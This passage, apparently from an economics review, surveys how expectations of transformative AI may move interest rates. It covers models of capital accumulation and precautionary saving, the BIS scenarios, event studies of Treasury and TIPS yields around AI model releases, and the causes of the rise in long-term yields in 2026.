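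Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It assumes that all households are identical and can all buy capital. When transformative AI arrives in the model, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. The wages that people earned then go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's control depends on how much capital it owned when AI arrived.

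The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's allocation of AI labour depends on its capital. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour, which replaces its own labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. Larger values give wealthier households a still larger share. The total amount of labour stays fixed, so one household can gain only at the expense of others.

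Capital therefore has two benefits. It pays an ordinary return, and it might win a share of everyone's future labour income. Bonds have no such second benefit, so they have to pay more to compensate. Roughly,

bond rate = return on capital + p × λ × (value of future labour income / capital),

where p is the probability that AI arrives next year. Suppose a household owns capital worth 300, the future labour income at stake is worth 1,000, p is 3% and λ is 1. Adding 1% to its capital costs 3 units and wins a claim worth 10 if AI arrives. The expected gain is 0.3, or 10% of the outlay. A bond would have to pay ten percentage points more than the ordinary return on capital to be equally attractive.

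For p, Maresca used two sets of forecasts. One came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the other from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which put more weight on the next few years. The model gives these interest rates in the first year after people form the beliefs:

| How AI labour is shared out | Cotra, 1-year | Cotra, 30-year | Metaculus, 1-year | Metaculus, 30-year |
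|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| In proportion to capital (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Strongly tilted to the rich (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

If nobody expected AI, both rates would be about 2.8%, so anything above that in the first row comes from growth expectations alone. This row matches the growth half of Chow and colleagues' argument. Growth expectations add three to four percentage points to the 30-year rate but almost nothing to the one-year rate, because AI probably won't arrive within a year. When λ is 1, the race to own capital adds another five to seven points to the 30-year rate. It raises the one-year rate even more, and under the Metaculus forecasts the one-year rate ends up above the 30-year rate.

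Real yields of around 3% in 2026 are far below the rates in the second and third rows, so either most investors don't hold such beliefs or the race is much weaker than in the model. Maresca acknowledges that the forecasts come from people who follow AI closely and probably differ from what the average household expects. Households in the model also save an extreme amount, starting at about 80% of output. Without the race, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be rich. Maresca compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone gives up consumption and nobody ends up with a larger share.

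The rise in rates also depends on the assumption that a household's share of AI labour is determined only by the capital it owns. If bonds earned their holders the same share, households would accept the same return on bonds as on capital. In Maresca's model, the return on capital falls as people accumulate more of it, so competing for AI labour through total wealth rather than capital alone could lower interest rates, even among identical households.

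In both of Maresca's models, people save because they fear losing their wages, but the models differ in which assets people can buy. Safe rates rise if everyone can buy capital, because bonds then compete with an asset that gives its owner a claim on the AI economy, and fall if workers can buy only bonds. According to Blockworks, Maresca describes the two papers as the ends of the theoretical range.

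Real households fall between these two extremes. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a share fund, but people with few savings can't buy enough of it to replace a salary. If such people could buy shares that did well when AI displaced them, they would bid up those shares instead of bonds. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, uses this kind of demand to explain high AI share prices.

### When the gains go to people who save

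Interest rates could also fall even if workers save nothing. Suppose workers receive 60 of a national income of 100 and spend all of it, while owners of capital spend 40 cents of each extra dollar. If automation moves 5 units of income from workers to owners, workers spend 5 less and owners spend 2 more. Unless somebody else invests the missing 3 units or borrows them to spend, demand falls short of what the economy can produce. A lower interest rate encourages that investment and borrowing.

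Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, build this into a model in which workers take no part in financial markets and spend every dollar they earn. Capitalists, by contrast, enjoy holding wealth for its own sake, and save a larger part of their income as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, their saving decisions imply a real interest rate of

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 − φc / a^ξ),

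where ρ is impatience, c is a capitalist's consumption and a is the capitalist's wealth. The parameter φ measures the desire to hold wealth, and ξ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how fast that desire weakens as wealth grows.

Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 4%, ξ is one half, and φc / a^ξ starts at 0.02. The interest rate is then 1.9%. It falls to 1.1% if capitalists' wealth and consumption both double, and to −0.2% if both quadruple. Capitalists who already consume a lot gain little from consuming more, so they are willing to hold wealth at a lower return.

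In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the natural rate rises at first because firms need funds to invest in the machines that will do the work. Later, weak spending by workers pulls it down, possibly below zero. A central bank that can't cut its policy rate below zero may then be unable to make borrowing cheap enough to keep everyone employed. In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), AI also lowers interest rates over time by moving income to owners who save much of it.

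Interest rates could therefore be high during an investment boom and low afterwards. Forward rates for the years after the boom would be more informative than the ten-year yield, if investors look that far ahead.

Fornaro and Wolf's model can also produce an unusual combination of fast productivity growth, a weak labour market and high inflation early in the rise of AI. Automation reduces firms' demand for labour, so real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed. Because employers rarely cut nominal wages, the adjustment comes through higher prices. In the model, monetary policy that maintains full employment turns the rise of AI into a boom, and Fornaro and Wolf do not forecast a slump.

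Cho and Williams (2026) found that the natural rate is correlated with the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers. The model would explain that correlation, though ageing and slower productivity growth also changed the natural rate in the decades before the pandemic.

### Saving against the risk of losing a job

Workers need not expect lower incomes on average in order to save more. It is enough that some of them will lose badly and nobody knows who. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* gives this as a possible reason for AI to lower interest rates: households that fear displacement save more and buy safe assets. (PIMCO manages large bond funds, so it benefits when yields fall.)

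The effect can be large. Suppose each worker has a 5% chance of losing their job to AI next year and cutting consumption by 40%. The other 95% will consume 4.2% more, so average consumption grows by 2%. With γ = 1 and impatience of 1%, workers who were sure of 2% growth would require an interest rate of 3.0%. With the risk of losing their job, they accept 1.5%. If γ is 2, the same risk lowers the rate from 5.1% to −0.4%.

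Precautionary saving matters more here than in the Euler equation for the whole economy, because one person's consumption varies much more than total consumption. In the example with γ = 1, if workers could fully insure one another, each would be sure of 2% growth and the rate would stay at 3.0%. Unemployment benefits provide some of this insurance. Interest rates already reflect the risk of job loss that workers faced before AI, so only an increase in that risk would lower rates further.

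Uncertainty about the whole economy has a similar effect, which is why the safe interest rate rises so little in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that US government bond yields could also fall because faster growth would raise tax revenue more than spending.

### The BIS's four scenarios

The BIS's 2026 annual report includes simulations that combine some of these forces. In the underlying model, AI can automate a growing share of tasks, workers spend a different fraction of their income than capital owners do, and firms invest in further automation only if they expect enough customers.

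If business continues as usual, output grows at 2% a year and the natural rate stays where it was before AI. If AI gives a limited boost to productivity, growth and the natural rate are both permanently somewhat higher. In the transformative scenario, AI improves itself, growth keeps accelerating and the labour share falls towards zero. The natural rate also rises in this scenario, because faster productivity growth makes capital more valuable to firms.

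The fourth scenario, which the BIS calls a demand bottleneck, starts with faster growth and a higher natural rate. But workers who lose their jobs spend less, so firms expect their market to shrink and stop automating. Growth then slows to below its old trend, and the natural rate falls below its pre-AI level. The labour share falls by less than in the transformative scenario.

A falling labour share is therefore not enough to predict which way interest rates will go. The share falls furthest in the transformative scenario, yet the natural rate rises there. The BIS concludes that the outcome depends on how much AI profits rely on consumer spending, how quickly competition reduces those profits, and how soon AI products and equipment become obsolete. No one can yet measure these three factors well.

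Even in 2040, economists might not be able to tell from the natural rate which of the four BIS scenarios had come true. The BIS puts the 2040 rate between zero and 2% in all four, and today's estimates of the US natural rate already differ by about two percentage points.

Other data will have to help, because several mechanisms move the safe rate in the same direction:

| Mechanism | Effect on safe rates | What else should happen |
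|---|---|---|
| Most people expect to be richer | Up, mainly at long maturities | Households save less |
| People race to own capital | Up, including at short maturities | Saving soars; capital earns less than bonds |
| Workers expect to lose income and can buy only bonds | Down | Workers save more; the equity premium widens |
| Income moves to people who save much of it | Up during the investment boom, then down | The labour share falls; consumer demand weakens |
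| More workers fear losing their jobs | Down | Households save more even if average income rises |
| Firms stop automating for lack of customers | Up at first, then down | Growth rises, then falls below its old trend |

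## How Treasury yields move when new AI models are released

Long-term interest rates depend on government borrowing, ageing, inflation and much else, so their level alone is a poor guide to what investors think about AI. An event study instead measures how prices move in the days around a particular kind of news. If researchers average over enough events, unrelated influences should roughly cancel out.

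Andrews and Farboodi applied this method to releases of AI models, and later studies build on their work. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The first model is GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, and the last is GPT-5.2. A release gives investors new evidence of how capable AI is becoming, with less direct news about any firm's finances than an earnings report.

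Yields on long-term Treasury bonds fell around these AI model releases, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) fell too. On the simplest theory, yields should instead rise when AI advances faster than investors expected. The ordinary 30-year yield moved by ten times as much between February and October 2026, so falls of this size could easily be a coincidence, and much of the paper is about whether they are.

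### Separating one release from the next

Andrews and Farboodi measured yields from 15 trading days (three weeks) before each release to 15 days after it, and also from 30 days before to 30 days after. The windows start early because some people learn about a model before the public does. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

Windows this long overlap. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, and two of those are two days apart. The longer windows contain 61 trading days each, or 1,830 in total, while the whole period has about 800. A simple average would count many days several times and attribute the effects of one release to another.

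The authors therefore used a regression that divides each day's change in yields among the releases nearby:

change in yield on day t = sum of α_j over all releases near day t + unexplained change,

where j is the number of trading days from the release to day t, and α_j is the typical change on that day of the window. For example, 8 August 2025 came three trading days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and one day after OpenAI released GPT-5. With 15-day windows, the regression treats that day's change as α₃ + α₁, plus noise. Adding up α_j from the first day of the window to the last gives the total response to a typical release.

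This assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects of neighbouring releases simply add up. The authors acknowledge that neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but they think an imperfect correction is better than none.

### Could the falls be chance?

With only 30 releases, the usual statistical formulas are unreliable, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real result with artificial ones. In the permutation test, they drew 5,000 random lists of dates, each with as many dates in each calendar year as the real list, and ran the same regression on each. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had nothing to do with yields. If 1% of the random lists gave a larger fall than the real one, the p-value would be 2%, because the test also allows for unusually large rises.

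The permutation test assumes that labs' release dates are as good as random within each year. That is wrong if one lab's release prompts a rival to rush out its own. The time-shift test avoids this problem by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. If releases don't affect yields, the shifted histories should produce falls just as large as the real one.

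The time-shift test has its own weaknesses. It assumes that daily changes in yields followed the same pattern throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release it includes, so it leaves out the eight most recent release dates, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

Each test produces 12 p-values for each window, one for each of seven Treasury and five TIPS maturities. Anyone who looks at 12 results has a good chance of finding a small p-value by luck. To correct for this, the authors compared the largest fall among the 12 bonds with the largest fall among the same 12 in each artificial result. The corrected p-values are:

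| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought AI forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed AI forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When all 30 releases are included, only one of the four results is significant at the 5% level. Testing two windows also makes it more likely that one result looks significant by chance. A simple correction is to double the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. So the evidence that yields fall around releases in general is only suggestive. It is stronger for the 17 releases in the second row, where the same correction gives 0.014 and 0.06.

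Other news could still have caused the falls. The most obvious candidate is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of both GPT-4 and Claude 1. Leaving out 14 March, or any other single release date, makes little difference. Leaving out two or three can make the result for the 17 releases statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. At long maturities, the result also holds when the authors control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news, and when they draw the random dates from days with Fed meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

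### Good and bad news about AI progress

Some releases impress people and others disappoint them. To tell them apart, Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasting platform Metaculus, where more than 1,900 people have predicted when a single AI system will first pass a set of tests. The system must hold up in conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as an AI, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. They compared the median predicted date 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after. The predicted date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

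Nearly all of the fall in yields came around the 17 releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner. Around the other 13, yields moved little more than they did around random dates. A significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, so the study also ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. For the ten-year TIPS yield, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 over 15-day windows, meaning that yields tended to fall most where the forecast date moved earlier by the most. The corrected p-value across all the bonds was 0.003. But with 30-day windows, the correlation was only 0.22 and the corrected p-value was 0.441.

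If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, and it didn't. The paper suggests that the 13 releases were not really bad news. Another Metaculus forecast, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the first group of releases and 0.5 points around the second. But this forecast has been above 95% since autumn 2023, with little room to rise, so it is weak evidence about the 2025 releases.

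Another problem with this explanation is that prices should already reflect the progress investors expect, so releases should disappoint investors about as often as they impress them. If nearly every release was good news, anyone who noticed could have profited by buying long-term bonds a few weeks before the next one. Either AI progress kept exceeding investors' expectations for three years, which is possible, or some of the pattern is luck.

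Metaculus forecasts are also an imperfect measure of what investors learned. The forecasters don't bet money, and few of them are likely to trade Treasury bonds for a living. The choice of question also matters. In the September 2025 version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi found that forecasts for a weaker form of general AI shifted to earlier dates around releases, while forecasts on the harder question, which they now use to divide the releases, showed no clear movement.

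Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the labs, moved consistently around either group of releases, apart from brief stretches early in the window. This may be because share prices are noisy. If Nvidia's share price typically moves by 3% a day, it will typically move by about 23% over 61 trading days. The average over 17 releases would then still be off by almost 6% by chance, enough to hide a substantial effect.

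### What has changed since 2025

The first version (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, in *Pricing Transformative AI*) reported an average fall in yields of more than 12 basis points around 15 releases in 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi took this as a sign that releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. The July 2026 version covers twice as many releases and adds the regression, the time-shift test and the split by Metaculus forecasts. It also gives much more space to explanations in which investors are not pessimistic about growth.

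The list of releases has also changed. The earlier versions included DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, but the latest leaves it out of its main sample. Adding 14 releases by DeepSeek and Meta gives a similar pattern with weaker statistical support. The latest version also moves the date for xAI's Grok 1.5 by seven weeks and replaces the full release of OpenAI's o1 with a preview that came out 12 weeks earlier. Christensen and Rudebusch, who use nearly the same list, moved Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 2025 to December 2024. Each change is defensible, but choosing the 30 dates takes a lot of judgement.

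Research from September 2025 found that Treasury yields moved by ordinary amounts around AI model releases, but tended to move in the same direction. The researchers had expected large movements, some up and some down, as investors learned more than usual about AI. A small, steady effect of the releases would produce the pattern they found, but so could an unrelated trend.

### Three-day windows and the natural rate

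Even the shorter windows cover six weeks, during which many other events can move the bond market. Christensen and Rudebusch argue that a study should look only at the days immediately around the news, because investors with money at stake have every reason to react quickly. They used three-day windows, from the day before each release to the day after. Their sample has 26 release dates up to September 2025, which gives 75 trading days once overlaps are removed.

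They wanted to know whether AI news could explain the rise in r*, the natural rate of interest. They took four daily estimates of r*, each from a model that removes the term premium from bond yields, and added up only the changes on the 75 days.

Over those days, r* fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, depending on the model used to estimate it. Over the whole period since its low point in 2020 or 2021, it rose by 96 to 147 basis points, or a little over one percentage point on average. AI releases therefore do not explain the rise. They could not have explained all of it, since r* was already rising in 2021, well before ChatGPT was released.

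The statistical support for this fall is modest, since it is significant at the 10% level for three of the four estimates and at the 5% level for only one. Christensen and Rudebusch also found that r* fell by 6 to 39 basis points around Fed meetings, so a fall of this size is not unique to AI news. r* rose around news about government budgets, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the total increase. Most of the increase happened on days without any of these three kinds of news.

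Research by the asset manager PIMCO found a similar pattern in the real forward rate for years five to ten. On 43 release days since January 2023, including those of DeepSeek models, the rate fell by a total of about 100 basis points, but it rose by about 100 over the whole period.

Short windows are less likely to pick up other news, but they miss any reaction to early leaks. In Christensen and Rudebusch's data, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by an average of about four basis points per release, well under half of the largest average falls over the longer windows. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, so if leaks are the cause, three-day windows miss much of the effect.

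Leaks may not come early enough to explain a fall in yields that starts three weeks before a release. METR got access to GPT-4.5 only a week ahead. In a betting market on when OpenAI would release GPT-5, the odds began to shift four days before the release, although information about the model had been coming out gradually for months. The early fall in yields could reflect such gradual news, or something unrelated to AI.

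### Open-weight models

Almost all the models in these studies are closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters, or weights, to itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the event study with 24 closed and 23 open-weight models, adding releases by Meta, Alibaba and the French lab Mistral, among others.

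Treasury yields moved in opposite directions around closed and open-weight releases. From 15 trading days before a closed release to 15 days after it, the 30-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points relative to its trend. Around open-weight releases, it rose by 11 to 15 basis points. TIPS yields fell by 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by 7 to 9 around open-weight releases. When all 47 models were grouped together, the effect on yields was close to zero.

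The fall in yields around closed releases and the difference between closed and open-weight releases are more robust than the rise around open-weight releases. In some checks, including those with five-day windows, the rise is hard to distinguish from chance.

Open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from China, but Björkegren found no consistent difference in how yields moved according to a model's quality, its distance behind the best model of the time or, among open-weight models, whether the lab was Chinese. It also didn't matter whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later, which seems to contradict the main result of Andrews and Farboodi. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because among closed releases alone, yields fell more when forecasters came to expect AI sooner, as Andrews and Farboodi found. That estimate is very imprecise,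 however.

Growing AI capability alone does not easily explain this result, because open-weight and closed models use similar technology. Investors may care more about who profits from AI. Alternatively, open-weight models may raise interest rates by letting more firms build their own AI systems, which they borrow to do.

### How far beliefs would have to move

Andrews and Farboodi used a simplified model to work out what change in beliefs could produce the falls. It extends the formula for real interest rates from the theory of saving to forward rates:

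forward rate ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²n + other influences.

As before, ρ is impatience and γ is the dislike of uneven consumption. Here g is the growth in consumption that AI brings, and δ is the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that an extra dollar is worthless. The period lasts n years, and σ measures how unsure investors are about g. Uncertainty matters more over longer periods because an error in the growth rate compounds.

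Comparing forward rates for periods of different lengths helps separate the causes. If releases made investors less sure about growth, forward rates should fall more for longer periods. If releases changed g or δ, forward rates should shift by the same amount for all periods. TIPS forward rates for periods that start ten years ahead and last up to ten years fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, with almost no difference between shorter and longer periods, so greater uncertainty doesn't seem to be the cause.

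If the whole shift came from δ, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, the average release lowered that probability by 0.098 percentage points. If it all came from expected growth, g, and γ is 2, the average release lowered g by 0.049 percentage points a year. A mixture is also possible. The first two versions of the paper put the shift at 0.132 and 0.208 points, but the authors later said that the 0.132 figure came from the wrong sample.

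These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The model treats society as a single consumer with complete markets, and assumes that AI's lasting effect on growth begins only after ten years. It also assumes that beliefs about growth are unrelated to beliefs about extreme outcomes, although more powerful AI might well make both growth and extreme outcomes more likely. The authors consider some of these assumptions implausible.

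The totals are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, so investors who expected 2% growth in late 2022 would expect only 0.5% three years later. The yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 points, so it would have had to start at least that high, which amounts to a 59% chance over 30 years. A probability that high would have added about three points to the 30-year real yield, which was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. News between releases could have pushed beliefs back up, but totals this large are a good reason to look for other explanations.

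### Less fear, lower growth or losses for bondholders

A reduced chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. It would raise the prices of ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS by the same percentage, but ordinary bonds gained more at maturities of nine years and above, a difference that is only marginally significant. It would also be odd for investors to think either extinction or unlimited abundance had become less likely just when forecasters were expecting powerful AI sooner.

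Lower growth expectations fit the evidence only a little better. Some economists think AI could slow growth, for instance by replacing workers without making production much more efficient. But if investors had become gloomier about the economy, they should have demanded a higher corporate spread, the extra yield for lending to companies instead of the government. The spread narrowed slightly around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward and widened around the 13 that pushed them back, which suggests that investors saw faster AI progress as good news for companies.

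Faster progress could be good for companies and still lower yields if the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose from it, as in Maresca's model of workers who cannot own capital. Yields could also fall if the gains go to rich households that save much of them. Both explanations are compatible with higher expected growth. They might also explain Björkegren's result, if investors think closed models concentrate profits in a few firms while open-weight models spread the gains more widely. But both explanations imply that people want to save more, and Christensen and Rudebusch find no support for them in data on saving rates.

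Good news about AI could also lower interest rates by leading firms to postpone investment. Firms that expect much better technology soon may wait before buying equipment they can't resell, which would reduce their demand for funds. The AI industry itself seems unlikely to be postponing investment, given the huge sums that technology firms are spending on data centres, but firms that use AI could be.

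### Whether AI growth makes government debt safer

All of these explanations treat Treasury bonds as safe. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron drop that assumption in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds less risky, which would lower yields even if investors became more optimistic about AI.

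They start from the idea that the government has to repay its debt out of future primary surpluses, meaning tax revenue minus all spending except interest. Revenue grows slightly faster than the economy, because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Much of the spending doesn't grow with the economy. The cost of health care for the elderly depends mainly on how many elderly people there are, and pensions already being paid rise with prices instead of wages.

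The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion, while mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. The total deficit over the decade would rise by $388 billion. This is less than the $529 billion difference between those two figures, presumably because slower growth also lowers interest rates, which reduces interest payments. Faster growth should have roughly the opposite effects.

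From these figures, Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4% of its market value of $32.1 trillion. The estimate allows for the higher real interest rates that faster growth should bring. Without that allowance, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. With an extra 0.5 points of growth, debt in 2055 would be about 124% of GDP instead of 172%.

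If investors fully priced in the $1.3 trillion, nominal Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points, according to the article's main text, though its notes give 101 for the same case. The three authors found that the ten-year yield fell by an average of 6.6 basis points in three-day windows around 17 releases. By their estimates, each release would have to raise expected growth by about 0.01 percentage points or less to have this effect, which is much easier to believe than a fall of 0.049 points.

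The valuation of the debt depends heavily on surpluses after 2055. The CBO's forecasts imply deficits for the next 30 years with a present value of −$12.5 trillion, so later surpluses must be worth $44.6 trillion today to match the debt's current market value. The $44.6 trillion is calculated from that market value rather than forecast.

Congress might also undo the gain by responding to higher revenue with tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. PIMCO adds that the calculation leaves out any increase in transfer payments, which could be large if AI puts many people out of work.

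This explanation only works if investors already see Treasury bonds as risky. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) argues that the premium investors will pay for the safety of these bonds has already shrunk. If AI news reduced the risk of default, the cost of insuring against a US default should fall around releases. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of five-year default insurance, even though five-year Treasury yields fell. Corporate spreads should also have widened as Treasury bonds became safer relative to company debt, but they didn't widen around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward.

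Investors might instead worry that the government will let inflation erode its debt, which default insurance doesn't cover. Less fear of inflation would explain a fall in ordinary Treasury yields, but not the fall in TIPS yields.

Safer government debt should reduce the term premium but leave r* unchanged, so comparing the two provides another test. PIMCO estimates that a lower term premium accounts for about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases. Christensen and Rudebusch's figures suggest a similar share. On their 75 days, the real forward rate for years five to ten fell by a total of about 63 basis points, and r*, which covers the same years without the term premium, fell by 23 to 35. Safer government debt could therefore explain roughly half of the fall in real rates, but not the fall in r*.

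## Why long-term yields rose in 2026 and how much AI explains

Treasury yields have tended to fall around releases of AI models, but over 2026 as a whole they rose sharply. The 30-year yield was 4.61% on the day before the US war with Iran began, according to Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher*. Around the start of October it reached 5.69% and the ten-year yield reached 5.34%, both the highest since 2002, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). (Morningstar's slightly lower peak for the 30-year yield, 5.664%, is presumably a closing figure.) The ten-year yield fell to 4.84% in early November, then rose back above 5%. On 3 December it closed at 5.07%, with the 30-year yield at 5.42%, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026).

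Real yields rose too. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% at the end of March 2026 and 3.31% on 3 December. The ten-year real yield that day was 2.93%. Other countries had similar increases. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) reported for Reuters that, in mid-August, ten-year real yields in Britain and Germany were around their highest in more than a decade.

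The Fed held its policy rate steady until September, when it raised it for the first time in three years (CBS News, *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high*, 2026). On 28 October it kept the rate at 3.75% to 4%, although two policymakers, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted another increase (Gioino, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, 2026). Analysts still expected an increase on 9 December even after a weak jobs report on 4 December (InfoQuest, *บอนด์ยีลด์ร่วง หลังสหรัฐเผยจ้างงานวูบในเดือนพ.ย*, 2026).

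### What each explanation predicts

Investors and economists have blamed the rise on hopes of faster growth, borrowing to build data centres, government deficits and inflation. Some also point to a higher term premium. In theory, these causes should leave different traces:

| Cause | Real yields | Inflation breakevens | Corporate spreads | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors expect AI to speed up growth | Up, including at distant dates if the growth lasts | Little change | Narrower | Up, even where growth stays slow |
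| Firms borrow to build data centres | Up while the boom lasts | Little change | Wider, especially for technology firms | Up |
| Governments run large deficits | Up, partly through the term premium | Little change, unless investors fear inflation | Narrower | Up, most where deficits are large |
| Inflation stays high | Up for a few years, if central banks raise rates | Up | Wider if high rates threaten growth | Up where inflation is also high |
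| Central banks stop buying bonds | Up, mostly at long maturities | Little change | Unclear | Up where central banks used to buy |

Higher long-run inflation expectations explain none of the rise in long-term yields that remained in December. On 3 December, the breakeven inflation rate (the nominal yield minus the real yield) was about 2.1% for both ten and 30 years. The 30-year rate had been close to 2.3% for five years. Inflation expectations may explain some of the October peak in yields, when the ten-year breakeven was about 2.4%.

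Inflation could also have raised real yields by making investors expect tighter policy from the Fed. In August, Warsh (2026) told the central banking conference in Jackson Hole, in a speech titled *In Our Time*, that consumer prices had risen 3.7% over the past year on the Fed's preferred measure. In April, Garvey (2026), a strategist at the Dutch bank ING, thought worry about inflation was the main reason yields were rising. By early December, traders expected at least three rate increases by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026).

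But a few years of high policy rates have little effect on the 30-year yield. If investors came to expect short-term rates to be 1.5 percentage points higher for five years, the ten-year yield would rise by 0.75 points and the 30-year yield by only 0.25. The 30-year yield rose by 0.8 points between the eve of the war and 3 December, so most of that rise must have a longer-lasting cause.

Forward rates support this. The ten-year and 30-year real yields on 3 December imply a real interest rate of roughly 3.5% for 2036 to 2056, up from an equivalent rate of about 1.6% at the end of 2022. Few people expect the data-centre boom to last until 2036, so competition for funds during the boom is unlikely to explain such high rates after it. Technology firms could still have raised distant rates by selling a lot of long-dated bonds, which investors will hold only for a higher term premium. UBS's *Navigating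 higher long-end yields* lists these bond sales and government deficits among the causes of higher yields.

Corporate bond spreads don't suggest that technology firms are borrowing more than the market can easily absorb. In August, Warsh described these spreads as near the low end of their historical range. One would expect wider spreads if company borrowing were the main pressure on yields, although an average across all companies could hide wider spreads for technology firms. Narrow spreads are consistent with both hopes of growth and heavy government borrowing, so they can't separate those two causes.

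The rise in other countries is hard to interpret because their governments are borrowing heavily as well. Robertson put this year's deficit at about 6% of GDP in the US, 5% in France and 4% in Britain. A fund manager at Mirabaud told him that defence, energy security and infrastructure matter more for European yields than AI. A strategist at Barclays added that central banks have stopped the bond purchases that had held yields down. ABN AMRO makes the same point in *Rising bond yields*, and expects term premiums to rise in Europe too.

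### Estimates of AI's share

ING's strategists attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI and consider inflation and government deficits the main causes. They attribute about 70% of AI's share to expectations of faster productivity growth and 25% to bond sales by AI companies. The News International reports these percentages without the calculation behind them, so they are best treated as an informed judgement.

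If ING means the rise in the 30-year yield from 4.61% to 5.69%, its estimates imply that AI added about 0.22 points, of which 0.15 came from growth expectations and 0.05 from borrowing. Chow and colleagues estimated that real rates rise by an average of 0.53 points for each extra point of expected growth. On that basis, the 0.15 points would mean that investors have raised their forecasts of annual growth by about 0.3 points. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) cites a study which found that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. The increase in investors' forecasts is at the bottom of that range and far below what transformative AI would produce.

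Jacob Manoukian, head of US investment strategy at JPMorgan Private Bank, also thinks bond investors may expect AI to raise productivity. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that he offered this as a more positive interpretation than worries about debt and inflation. He did not say how much of the rise in yields it explains. Stable breakevens, narrow spreads and high forward rates fit his view, but they fit the deficit explanation equally well.

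Those who emphasise AI borrowing point to its rapid growth. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies sold almost $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to Robertson. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to sell more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In late November, the Bank of England warned that such borrowing is adding to risks in the global financial system. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble in one place more likely to spread.

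The US government's $1.9 trillion deficit is about six times as large as technology firms' bond sales. A deficit that was already large can explain high yields, but it explains this year's rise only if the deficit grew or investors became more worried about it. Technology firms' bond sales, by contrast, have nearly tripled in a year.

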